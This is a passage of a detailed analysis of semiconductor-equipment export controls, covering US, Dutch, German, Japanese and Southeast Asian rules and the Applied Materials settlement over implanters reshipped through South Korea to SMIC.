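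Suppose a Korean toolmaker builds a deposition machine of a type listed in 3B001, using its own designs and no American parts. One of the machine's pressure gauges contains a small control chip from a fab in Taiwan that etches its wafers with machines from Lam Research. Lam's etchers are products of American technology, and the regulations treat them as a "major component" of the fab because they are essential to production. Because the deposition machine contains a chip from that fab, US law applies to the machine if the toolmaker knows it is going to China.

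A note in Part 734 confirms that one integrated circuit is enough to bring a foreign-made machine under the rule. It also counts packaging and testing as part of a chip's production, so an American tester at a packaging plant has the same effect as an American etcher at the fab. Three of the five leading toolmakers are based in the United States, so there can be few commercial fabs without any American equipment. If a machine's control chip came from a US fab instead, the zero threshold for American content would apply. All modern chipmaking machines contain chips, so very few fall outside both rules.

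A toolmaker may still find it hard to trace each chip. It can ask its suppliers for a written certificate saying whether their products would fall under US law in a restricted sale. The Commerce Department provides a model certificate but does not require it or consider it sufficient on its own. For most machines, the toolmaker may as well assume that US law would apply.

The two rules for chipmaking equipment differ in the machines and recipients they cover:

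| | Equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Selected types in 3B001 and 3B002, including advanced etchers, deposition machines and scanners | Most other chipmaking equipment on the control list, including 3B991 to 3B994 |
| Recipients in China | Everyone | Companies with a footnote 5 mark, and anyone at a plant that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM |
| Knowledge needed | That the machine is going to China | That one of these companies or plants is involved |

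Footnote 5 is a mark the Commerce Department adds to some names on the Entity List. A listed company without the mark still needs a licence for items under US jurisdiction, but the footnote 5 rule does not extend that jurisdiction to foreign-made items just because the company is listed. US rules on foreign-made items cover a plant that makes advanced logic or DRAM whether or not its owner is on the Entity List. They cover a flash memory plant, even one that makes chips with more than 128 layers, only if its owner has a footnote 5 mark.

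The suspended Affiliates Rule would considerably widen the reach of footnote 5. It would treat a company as a footnote 5 company if listed parties together owned at least half of it and at least one of them had the footnote 5 designation. For example, a company would qualify if a footnote 5 company owned 10 per cent of it and another listed company owned 40 per cent.

The footnote 5 rule covers components shipped on their own more clearly than the equipment rule does. It lists whole entries, whose headings include specially designed components, while the equipment rule lists individual paragraphs that mostly describe machines. An older foreign direct product rule for national security items may also cover some of these components. It would probably apply to a generator made abroad from American drawings for a single 3B001 etcher.

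The shared generator can reach China more easily. The American supplier might make it in Malaysia, with little American content, and sell it to a Shanghai toolmaker that is on the Entity List but has no footnote 5 mark. That sale may fall outside US jurisdiction, and therefore outside the Entity List requirement. But US law applies if the supplier knows that the generator will go into an etcher ordered by a footnote 5 fab. A supplier that sells standard products from a catalogue may know very little about its customers' customers.

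### The exemption for 33 countries

The United States exempts shipments from 33 countries from the licence requirements of both December 2024 rules. The list includes Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on it. The exemption depends on the country a shipment leaves from, not the home country of the factory's owner.

An exempt shipment still has to comply with the exporting country's own law. The exemption is partly diplomatic, since Japan and the Netherlands already had their own controls and were reluctant to have the United States license their exports. But they have not adopted every American restriction. An advanced etcher from Japan might need only a Japanese licence, while a similar machine from South Korea would need an American one.

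The exemption is also easier to withdraw than a treaty commitment. Under the foreign direct product rules, an exempt machine can remain within US jurisdiction even though it needs no American licence. The Commerce Department could therefore restore the licence requirement by removing a country from the list, without needing a new legal basis for jurisdiction. This gives Washington some leverage over its allies, but if it used that leverage against Japan or the Netherlands, it would lose much of the goodwill on which their cooperation depends.

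An older provision with a narrower test removes the de minimis threshold for the less precise immersion scanners in 3B993 when they are intended for making advanced logic chips, but only if the country that first exported the scanner does not control it. Japan added such scanners to its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. This provision encourages allies to match American controls more directly than a general list of exempt countries does, because each country must control that specific machine to keep the threshold.

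The chip test covers nearly every advanced machine in principle, but its practical effect is narrower because the exemption removes the home countries of ASML and Tokyo Electron, the two largest toolmakers outside the United States. The rules matter most for factories and smaller toolmakers in countries without an exemption, especially in Asia.

### The letters about Hua Hong

The Commerce Department can also restrict exports without publishing a rule, by sending individual companies "is-informed" letters telling them that certain shipments now need a licence. In April 2026 it used such letters to halt some shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, made the letters public in a report that Newsmax published as *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026).

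At least a few companies received letters, probably including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. The restrictions covered tools and other materials for Fab 6 in Shanghai and for a plant called 8a, which Reuters' sources believed was under construction. They were also meant to stop shipments to Huali Microelectronics, the group's contract chipmaking business. One source said American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. Applied Materials' shares fell 5.8 per cent on the day the news spread.

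Section 744.23 already requires a licence for sales to a plant that makes advanced-node chips, but Huali's website describes Fab 6 as a 28/22-nanometre plant, which falls outside the American definition. Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre process there with support from SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei, and planned to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Other sources said Huawei intended to move part of its AI chip production to Hua Hong. An American toolmaker could have reached different conclusions about whether it needed a licence, depending on whether it relied on the website or the news reports. The letters removed that uncertainty for the companies that received them.

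The letter does not bind a supplier that did not receive it, but the general rule does if the supplier knows that the plant makes advanced chips. After a public report of this kind, a maker of pumps or valves would find it hard to claim that it had no reason for suspicion, but it still would not know exactly which items or plants the government had in mind.

McGuire called the letters "overdue" but told Reuters they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. "No effect" is too strong, since replacing a machine from California with one from another factory can take months. His main point is sound, because a toolmaker with plants abroad may be able to supply the same customer from there. The regulations allow the department to notify companies individually about foreign-made items under the direct product rules, so it could cover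 many of these shipments. Hua Hong might also replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones, which a letter to an American company cannot prevent.

The department sent the same kind of letter in 2022 to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA about advanced fabs in China, and to Nvidia and AMD about AI chips. It later turned those restrictions into rules that applied to more companies. The Trump administration has sent such letters fairly often, according to Newsmax, but has not always followed them with regulations. When no regulation follows, suppliers without a letter may never see the exact terms that bind their competitors.

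## An ASML scanner under Dutch, German and Japanese rules

ASML assembles its lithography scanners in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, and buys most of the modules from other companies. Some of the most important modules come from Germany and California. Several governments can therefore restrict the delivery of a single scanner to a fab, and later the delivery of its spare parts.

### Where the modules come from

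Carl Zeiss SMT, in Oberkochen, Germany, makes the optics. Immersion scanners focus light mainly with lenses, while EUV scanners use only mirrors because glass absorbs EUV light. ASML has told investors that Zeiss is its only source of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical parts, and that it could hardly stay in business without them. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites this dependence as an example of how much a toolmaker can rely on one supplier.

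Trumpf, near Stuttgart, makes the carbon dioxide laser that drives the EUV light source. The laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns each one into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, makes other parts of this source, including the droplet generator. Cymer also makes the lasers for immersion scanners, which contain nothing from Trumpf. VDL ETG in Eindhoven builds frames and the modules that move wafers in and out of the machine.

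The table shows which licences these suppliers would need for modules designed specially for an EUV scanner.

| Module | Supplier | To ASML in Veldhoven | Directly to a fab in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and illuminator | Zeiss, Germany | None | German |
| Drive laser | Trumpf, Germany | None | German |
| Light source | Cymer, California | Normally none | American |
| Frame and wafer handler | VDL ETG, Netherlands | None, as no border is crossed | Dutch |

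Zeiss and Trumpf need no licence to supply ASML because most dual-use goods move freely within the EU. The exceptions are the especially sensitive goods listed in Annex IV of the dual-use regulation, and chipmaking equipment is not among them. Zeiss only has to state on its commercial documents that its mirrors need a licence if they leave the EU. Germany can require a licence for a transfer to another member state when the seller knows that the goods will then leave the EU, but not if a company in that state will first process them into something new, as ASML does when it builds a mirror into a scanner.

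The Dutch exporter is therefore the main checkpoint for complete scanners. ASML applies for one Dutch licence that covers the whole machine, and the German government does not separately approve the export. Germany has no counterpart to the American de minimis rule, so its control over a Zeiss mirror ends once the mirror is part of a Dutch machine. The United States keeps some control over Cymer's modules because they count towards the scanner's American content.

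The rules are different for spare parts. If Zeiss sent a replacement EUV mirror directly to China, it would apply for a licence from the German export control office, BAFA, without involving the Dutch government. If ASML sold the same mirror from a warehouse in Germany, it would apply to the Dutch authorities, who would have to consult Germany. Germany would normally have ten working days to object, and an objection would be binding. A spare light source from Cymer remains subject to US law even if ASML sends it from Veldhoven.

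Direct shipments by the big module makers are probably rare. ASML says its own engineers handle the EUV components that it ships to customers' fabs, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?*

### The Dutch orders and the overlay limits

EUV scanners were on the Wassenaar control list, and therefore on the EU's, long before the current controls. ASML has always needed a licence to send one to China, and the Dutch government has granted none since 2019. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by analysts who favour stricter controls, credits the first Trump administration with persuading the government to refuse. The government needed no new rule to refuse licences, so it could start granting them without changing the law.

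Immersion scanners needed a new rule because the Wassenaar resolution formula leaves them out. The Dutch government published one in its official gazette, the Staatscourant, in June 2023 (*Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023). Since 1 September 2023, the order has required a licence for exports outside the EU but not for transfers to other member states (law firm Baker McKenzie, 2023). The exporter applies to Dutch Customs, and the trade minister is responsible for the decision.

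The minister can withdraw a licence if the exporter gave wrong information or broke the licence's conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. That last ground gives the government broad discretion. Around the end of 2023, the government partly revoked ASML's licence for two models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

The order originally covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In September 2024 the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the licence requirement to less precise models. The present limits are in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), which moved the more precise group from the Dutch list to the EU's.

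| Scanner | Overlay on the same machine | Dutch licence needed since | List since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 1.50 nm or less | September 2023 | EU |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | September 2024 | Dutch |
| Older immersion models | Above 2.40 nm | Not listed | None |

Dry scanners are not listed either, because their calculated resolution is above 45 nanometres.

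Overlay matters most in multipatterning, where a fab splits one fine pattern over several exposures. Each exposure has to line up with the one before, and alignment errors spoil chips. But the limit of 1.50 nanometres is a poor way to separate machines that can make advanced chips from those that cannot. ASML's published overlay is 1.4 nanometres for the 2000i and 1.6 for a common version of the 1980i. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, fabs can use the 1980i to make 7-nanometre chips, though probably with much lower efficiency and yield.

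In response to the limit, Chinese buyers quickly stopped ordering the 2050i and 2100i, while their orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Chinese fabs officially wanted the 1980i for older kinds of chip, which it is also well suited to make, so the order figures do not show how many of the machines went to advanced production.

Under the Dutch order, ASML has needed a licence for every 1980i it exports from the Netherlands to China since September 2024, whoever the customer is. CNAS describes Chinese access to the older immersion scanners as "unfettered", and the committee treats them as machines that most Chinese companies may buy freely, but these descriptions apply to the American rules. The Dutch government has evidently approved many sales of the 1980i to China. By mid-2026 the United States was pressing allies not to renew licences for such machines, according to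 Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. The dispute about the 1980i is therefore largely about how the Netherlands uses a control it already has.

The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) extended the list further on 1 April 2025. It added certain instruments that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on patterned wafers, others that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres, and software that optimises mask patterns for deep-ultraviolet lithography.

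Three parts of the Dutch list matter for scanners already in China. The heading, like that of the Wassenaar entry, covers specially designed components and accessories. A separate paragraph covers equipment that lets a listed scanner process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour, which includes small upgrades as well as replacement modules. The list also covers the technology needed to "use" the 1980i, and "use" in EU export law includes maintenance and repair. The Dutch government could therefore restrict much of ASML's support for these machines through its licensing decisions.

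### A German part for an older scanner

Since the November 2025 change, a lens specially designed for the 2000i needs a licence for export from any EU country, because that scanner is on the EU list. A lens that fits only the 1980i remains on the Dutch list, which does not apply to German exporters. Some modules fit both models, and the EU list does not define "specially designed", so BAFA would have to decide whether such a module counts as specially designed for the 2000i.

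Germany has its own control list in Part I, Section B of the export list attached to its Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance. In 2024 it added quantum computers and some chip-related equipment, and the EU list added both subjects a year later. To control a part that fits only the 1980i, Germany would need either a national entry that matches the Dutch one or a decision on the individual case.

Under EU law, a member state can require a licence for an item on another member state's published national list after telling the exporter that the item may serve a use that threatens public security. German officials could use this rule to apply the Dutch entry to a Zeiss lens. They can also require a licence for an unlisted part that may have a military use in a country under an arms embargo. The EU's embargo on China dates from 1989, but it is a political declaration that member states interpret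 differently. The German economy ministry can also restrict a single transaction to protect Germany's security.

Officials can use these powers only if they hear about a shipment before it leaves. They would probably hear about a scanner lens, since Zeiss has one main customer for it and a close relationship with the authorities. They are less likely to notice a bearing or a sensor from a small workshop.

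In theory, the same gap exists for complete 1980i scanners. ASML can send one to another EU country without a licence, and the Dutch order does not control a later export by a company there. But ASML is unlikely to cooperate with such an export, and few buyers could install the machine without its help.

CNAS recommends adding Germany to the group of countries that coordinate chipmaking controls, because of its optics industry. German membership would add little control over new scanners, which the Dutch already license. It would add more control over replacement optics and over German companies that might supply Chinese scanner makers.

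### Japan's 23 items

Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Eleven are for depositing films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The rule applies to every destination and does not mention China. Exporters can use simpler bulk licences for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but shipments to China generally need individual licences.

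Japan's entry for immersion scanners has no overlay limit, so it covered Nikon's less precise models from the start. Otherwise, the two lists are similar because both governments chose narrow technical descriptions of advanced machines.

Most of the 23 items are complete machines. The clearest exception is the EUV pellicle, a membrane tens of nanometres thick that keeps dust off the mask. Mitsui Chemicals makes pellicles in Japan under licence from ASML, so a fab with a Dutch scanner may depend on a Japanese export licence for a part it must replace regularly.

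Japan also controls parts, but only those tied to a listed machine. Gigaphoton, Cymer's Japanese competitor, makes light sources for scanners, and a light source built only for immersion scanners would probably be controlled. Flow controllers from Horiba or valves from Fujikin are much less likely to be controlled, because many toolmakers use the same models in unlisted machines.

Japan has since extended its controls. In September 2024 it added know-how for the newest kind of transistor and electron microscopes for imaging chips, and in May 2025 it added another group of chip and quantum items. These additions covered advanced products, instruments and know-how rather than ordinary pumps and valves. In October 2025 Japan widened its controls on unlisted goods that could help make conventional weapons. That rule could apply to a component if the exporter knows of a military use, but it would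 rarely apply to a sale to a commercial toolmaker in Shanghai.

Japanese subsystem makers can therefore sell standard products fairly freely. Japan has no equivalent of the US Entity List that blocks ordinary sales to named Chinese chipmakers and toolmakers. According to the House committee, both Japan and the Netherlands do restrict some sales of complete machines based on the end user.

### Sales to restricted Chinese companies

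The best evidence on how these differences affect sales comes from the committee's report of October 2025. Committee staff collected sales data from the five leading toolmakers for financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. China spent $38 billion on these companies' products and services in 2024, which was 39 per cent of their revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022.

The committee then counted sales to "restricted" companies. It used this term for companies on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment, or on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, along with their known affiliates. The main comparison includes only sales made after a company was listed.

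On that measure, the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to restricted companies in 2024, while Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American companies' sales fell by 56 per cent from 2022 to 2024, while the combined sales of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. The committee concluded that American controls had created an "unlevel playing field".

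The gap almost disappears when the committee includes earlier sales to companies that were on a list by February 2025. These companies accounted for 20 per cent of Lam Research's and KLA's combined worldwide revenue in 2024 and 19 per cent of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's. The US government added several of the largest buyers, such as the Shenzhen memory chip maker SwaySure, to the Entity List only in December 2024, after the American companies had sold heavily to them.

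Lam is the clearest example. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of its Chinese revenue from companies already on a list fell from 29 to 7 per cent, while the share from all companies on a list by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 per cent. The committee suspects that Lam moved sales from restricted customers to others taking over the same role, but it does not claim that Lam or any other toolmaker broke the law. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, in which well-funded new fabs placed large orders and Lam filled them.

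There are several reasons to treat the comparison as approximate:

- The toolmakers supplied the data themselves, and the committee has not published the underlying documents.
- Their financial years end at different times. Applied Materials used an earlier version of the lists and left out affiliates, so the committee excluded it from some comparisons.
- The Treasury and Defense Department lists do not in themselves require an export licence, so some of the "restricted" sales would have been unrestricted for an American company too.
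- The committee converted ASML's sales at $1.14 to the euro. The average rate in 2024 was about $1.08, so its dollar figure for ASML is probably some 5 per cent too high.

One endnote also contradicts the main text. It reports that American sales to companies already on a list grew by 16 per cent, while the main text reports that they fell by more than half. The main text is more likely to be right, because its dollar amounts and percentages agree with each other.

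None of these problems is large enough to explain a fivefold difference in sales, but its cause is harder to establish. Some toolmakers told the committee that their sales to China jumped because customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, which freed machines for Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. ASML's sales are also weak evidence of unfair competition, since no American company makes comparable scanners. The complaint is stronger against Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials.

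American licensing was not especially strict either. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. The Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22. The rest were still pending or had been returned without a decision.

In early figures for 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level. The committee could not tell whether the two toolmakers had changed their policy or postponed deliveries.

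### Why the Dutch and Japanese rules are narrower

The Dutch trade minister said she had drafted the order as precisely as possible, to address the main risks without needlessly disrupting chip production (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The government cited the military uses of advanced chips and the country's unique position in the industry to justify the order, and insisted that it was "country-neutral".

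This reasoning leads to a different kind of rule from the American one. If the danger lies in a few advanced machines, officials need only list those machines and judge each customer when it orders one. The House committee considers almost the whole Chinese chip industry a danger because much of it belongs to the state, and it recommends controlling every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, including those that make car and appliance chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments have not accepted such a broad aim, and their companies would bear much of the cost.

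Fear of retaliation is another reason. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, to stop it from moving operations to China. According to CSIS, China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which disrupted carmakers in Europe and Japan and forced Honda to stop production in Mexico. China has since adopted regulations that let it punish foreign companies, which could include ASML, for complying with American export controls.

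Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister in 2026, objects mainly to the United States deciding for other countries. He told The Economist that each country is the best judge of what its companies should develop and of the risks. His government also sees a contradiction in American policy. Washington wants to stop sales of older scanners to China, but it lets Nvidia sell China its H200 AI processors, which fabs can make only with much newer machines.

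The Dutch have a fair point about the H200, but it is an argument for consistency rather than for selling more scanners. A scanner can help to make processors for decades, while a processor adds to China's computing capacity only once. ASML's interests also influence the Dutch government. The Economist reports that sales of deep-ultraviolet equipment and services to China brought in about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. That figure is probably too high, since CSIS puts the share from all of ASML's business in China at 27 per cent.

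### The alleged EUV machine in China

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's executives in a series of meetings that one of its EUV scanners might have reached China. ASML denied it and said it had never shipped China an EUV machine, or any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine".

ASML says it knows the location of all 340 EUV scanners it has built, including 26 no longer in use, and that none is in China. It monitors the machines online and says nobody else can transport them. The largest weigh about 180 tonnes. The Commerce Department has not said whether it has evidence, according to Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines*. ASML told The Economist that it had repeatedly asked for evidence and received none. People briefed on the claim called it "unverified"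 but "not unfounded".

It therefore seems very unlikely that there is a complete scanner in China. It would also need regular maintenance and spare parts that only ASML can provide. Chinese engineers, including some who used to work at ASML, have reportedly built their own EUV prototype, which might explain some of the suspicion.

Some industry experts think it is more likely that EUV components reached China through ASML's suppliers or other companies. ASML's denial does not rule this out, because it covers only what ASML itself shipped. The denial also excludes parts not specially designed for EUV, such as a standard pump or a sensor that ASML uses in several models. ASML could legally have sent many of these to China for its older scanners.

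Officials investigating a leak of this kind would need shipping records from ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf, Cymer and many smaller firms in several countries. Sjoerdsma said on 2 July 2026 that the Dutch government was not investigating the claim, but would if there were something to investigate.

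## American machines built in Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea

American toolmakers build many of their machines abroad, in their own plants or through contract manufacturers. A Californian company might ship an etcher to a Chinese fab from Penang, in Malaysia, with parts that never entered the United States. Malaysian law always applies to such a machine but controls far less than American law, which may also apply.

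### What the customs figures count

Singapore and Malaysia each supplied China with more chipmaking equipment in 2025 than the United States did directly. According to Nikkei Asia's analysis of Chinese customs data, republished by KrASIA (2026), imports from Singapore rose by more than 17 per cent to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about $2 billion, the lowest level since 2017.

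These figures are a poor guide to whose technology China is buying. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had nearly $19 billion of revenue in China in their 2025 financial years. Even if they had made every machine that came directly from the United States, those shipments would account for little more than a tenth of that revenue. Adding everything from Singapore and Malaysia brings the total to about $11 billion. Some of the remaining $8 billion probably came from machines built in other countries, and some came from maintenance and spare parts. Customs may record a spare pump simply as a pump, not as chipmaking equipment.

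When a product's parts come from several countries, customs officials usually record its origin as the country where it last became a substantially different product. A Lam etcher built in Penang therefore counts as Malaysian. The figures for Southeast Asia also include machines from non-American companies, such as the deposition machines that the Dutch company ASM builds in Singapore.

There are ordinary reasons for the shift, although it may look like evasion because it coincides with tighter American controls. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that American toolmakers are mainly adding capacity to serve customers outside the United States, and that Lam's American plants cannot meet demand. Lam's plant in Penang is now its largest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Applied Materials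 opened a $450 million plant in Singapore in early 2024, and KLA is spending $200 million on an expansion there. Such plants take years to plan, and Lam opened the one in Penang in 2021, a year before the United States restricted sales of advanced machines to all of China. China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods, which briefly reached 125 per cent in 2025, gave toolmakers another reason to ship from elsewhere.

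Moving production can still weaken American control over a sale. A machine from California is always under US jurisdiction, while one from Penang is covered only because of its American content or the foreign direct product rules. Some Chinese companies therefore need an American licence to buy the machine from California but not the one from Penang. The customs figures do not name the buyers, so they cannot show how many such sales took place.

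### Ion implanters finished in South Korea

One toolmaker did move production to keep supplying a restricted customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how Applied Materials sent ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea. The company had previously built such machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to China. At SMIC's fabs, the implanters were joined to outer enclosures and wafer-loading units from Singapore.

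In spring 2020 the company's trade compliance staff began planning a second route in case the United States restricted sales to SMIC. Workers in Gloucester would build part of each implanter and send it with the remaining parts to a subsidiary in South Korea, which would finish and test it before it went to China. The company called this "dual-build". It made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on 21 September. Four days later the company received a letter from BIS requiring a licence for many sales to SMIC, and a manager told employees that they needed to go "into hyper drive" on South Korea. SMIC joined the Entity List on 18 December, after which suppliers needed a licence to send it anything under US jurisdiction.

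The order lists 54 completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118.5 million. It also lists two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, worth $3.9 million each. TrendForce, citing Reuters, describes all 56 as shipments. The equipment fell under ECCN 3B991, a loosely controlled category for ordinary chipmaking machines, so most other Chinese fabs could have bought it without a licence.

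Applied Materials believed that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product, and that its American content did not bring it back under US law. Its staff drew up a checklist that gave heavy weight to the hours of labour in South Korea. If a shipment passed, they overrode the automatic block that the company's software placed on sales to SMIC. They accepted that the company could not ship the controlled American parts to SMIC on their own from any country.

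BIS rejected this reasoning. Substantial transformation is a test in customs law, and the export regulations do not mention it. BIS treated the equipment as American because production began in Gloucester after SMIC placed an order, and because nearly all the remaining parts, including foreign ones, also came from Gloucester. The company could not use the de minimis rule, which applies only to foreign-made goods, and BIS did not need the foreign direct product rules. An implanter could therefore be counted as Korean in trade statistics while being American under export law.

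The company's argument was especially weak for one group of modules, which supplied utilities to the high-current implanters. These modules were stored in South Korea and then shipped to China unchanged.

On 11 February 2026 BIS announced a settlement, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026). Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the equipment. BIS (2026) says this is the legal maximum and its second-highest penalty ever. The company must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027. If it fails to pay or complete the audits, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its exports. The staff and executives responsible have left the company. According to TrendForce, Applied Materials says the Justice Department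 and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed related investigations without taking action.

The violations BIS charged did not require proof that Applied Materials knew it was breaking the law, and BIS described the company's reading of the law as a misunderstanding. This view has some support, because the company applied for more than 100 licences for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, which would be strange if it were trying to hide the relationship. But it was plainly trying to avoid the licence requirement, since every other customer continued to receive its implanters from Gloucester.

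The penalty was larger than the revenue from the shipments, but it came more than three years after the last shipment. The company had feared losing over $1 billion a year if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. SMIC had said that a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its fabs. The settlement does not require anyone to recover the machines.

It is less clear what the case means for factories with a more international supply chain. BIS says that assembly abroad does not make equipment foreign when "little or no" foreign content reaches the factory from outside the United States. A plant in Penang that buys parts from several countries and supplies customers worldwide is very different from such a factory. BIS gives no percentage of foreign content that separates the two, and it does not say how much it mattered that dual-build served a single customer.

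Under the rules of 2020 to 2022, BIS did not claim jurisdiction over the enclosures and wafer-loading units from Singapore. The footnote 5 rule of December 2024 could cover the wafer-loading units for some customers, because each unit almost certainly contains a chip and Singapore is not an exempt country.

Global Engineering, a Korean contract manufacturer, supplied some of the labour, and Applied Materials expanded the contractor's facility for the work. BIS did not charge Global Engineering. The contractor could have been liable if it had known the shipments were illegal, because US rules forbid anyone to store, forward or service an item under US jurisdiction while knowing of a violation. But a contractor that trusted its customer's lawyers would have had little reason to question the arrangement.

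### The law where the goods leave

Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have their own export controls, but none has an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rules. Their laws mainly cover goods that leave or pass through their territory.

#### Malaysia

The Strategic Trade Act of 2010 governs exports from Malaysia. The draft presented to parliament, the *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, requires a permit to export a "strategic item" to any destination, including Singapore. Applicants must state how the item will be used. Malaysia bases its list of strategic items on the EU's, according to BIS's *Malaysia Export Control Information*. Companies must classify their own products, though the trade ministry can arrange for another agency to test them at the company's expense, as MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* explains.

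Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, brought a revised control list into force on 2 June 2025, according to MITI's *Announcements* (2025). The EU added its new controls on etchers only in November of that year. Unless MITI has updated its list since, an ordinary plasma etcher and its gas panel probably need no Malaysian permit. MITI's previous list dated from August 2023, so the ministry may take some time to copy the European additions.

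Malaysia can also control unlisted goods, but only if they may support weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them. An exporter who knows or suspects such a use must notify MITI at least 30 days before shipping. The ministry's directives apply this rule to ball bearings, AI chips and various goods with nuclear or missile uses, but apparently not to chipmaking equipment. The minister may also name restricted and prohibited buyers. Malaysia generally follows United Nations sanctions and has not copied the US Entity List.

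The directive on AI chips brings Malaysian law closer to American law. In *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), MITI tells applicants to attach a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's own classification, so a Malaysian permit for an American chip can depend on an American licence. MITI could write a similar directive for gas panels, but the legal basis would be weak because few gas panels are connected with weapons of mass destruction. In *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, Baker McKenzie doubts whether MITI will pursue even chip exports for other purposes. Adding the machines and their parts to the regular list would be simpler.

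The United States has some influence over these decisions. Article 5.2 of its trade agreement with Malaysia covers alignment on export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. But Malaysian officials may lack the information to enforce stricter rules. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December 2026 the trade minister told parliament that his government did not know who was importing Nvidia's AI chips and had asked Washington for a list of buyers. The government is unlikely to know more about imports of gas panels, which attract far less attention.

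#### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act similarly requires permits for listed goods and for unlisted goods connected with weapons of mass destruction. The government says it has no duty to enforce other countries' unilateral controls but does not want companies to use Singapore to get round them. In 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use the servers. Fraud requires a false statement, so the fraud law would not stop a company from openly selling an unlisted machine to a fab on the Entity List.

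Both countries can also prosecute people for offences committed abroad, as The Star's *Integrated controls on shipment of strategic goods* (2021) notes. They can use this power against a broker who arranges an illegal deal from another country, but it does not give Malaysia general control over a gas panel that left Penang legally and is later transferred in Shanghai.

#### South Korea

South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export goods on the Wassenaar list. The implanters in the Applied Materials case were probably not on that list, because it covers only specialised models and the United States classified Applied's machines under 3B991.

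South Korea's control on unlisted goods is broader than Malaysia's or Singapore's because it extends to conventional weapons. In its letter of September 2020, BIS warned Applied Materials of an unacceptable risk that goods for SMIC would have a military use. An exporter with that warning might have needed to consult the Korean authorities about the implanters, although BIS's order does not discuss Korean law.

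South Korea also has laws protecting know-how that it considers important to the national economy. Prosecutors have brought cases against former employees of Semes, Samsung's equipment subsidiary, over the transfer of cleaning-machine technology to China. These laws protect Korean companies' secrets, so they are of little use for controlling an American toolmaker's machine that a Korean contractor has assembled.

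#### Taiwan

Taiwan comes closest to the American approach. It has long required permits to send about a dozen kinds of wafer-processing equipment to China, including etchers, implanters and deposition machines. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted organisations, so Taiwanese exporters need permission to supply them. Foxsemicon, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, could therefore need a local permit for a sale that its competitors in Penang could make without one. However, the equipment categories cover machines, so a module sold separately to an unlisted customer may fall outside them.

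### Three shipments from Penang

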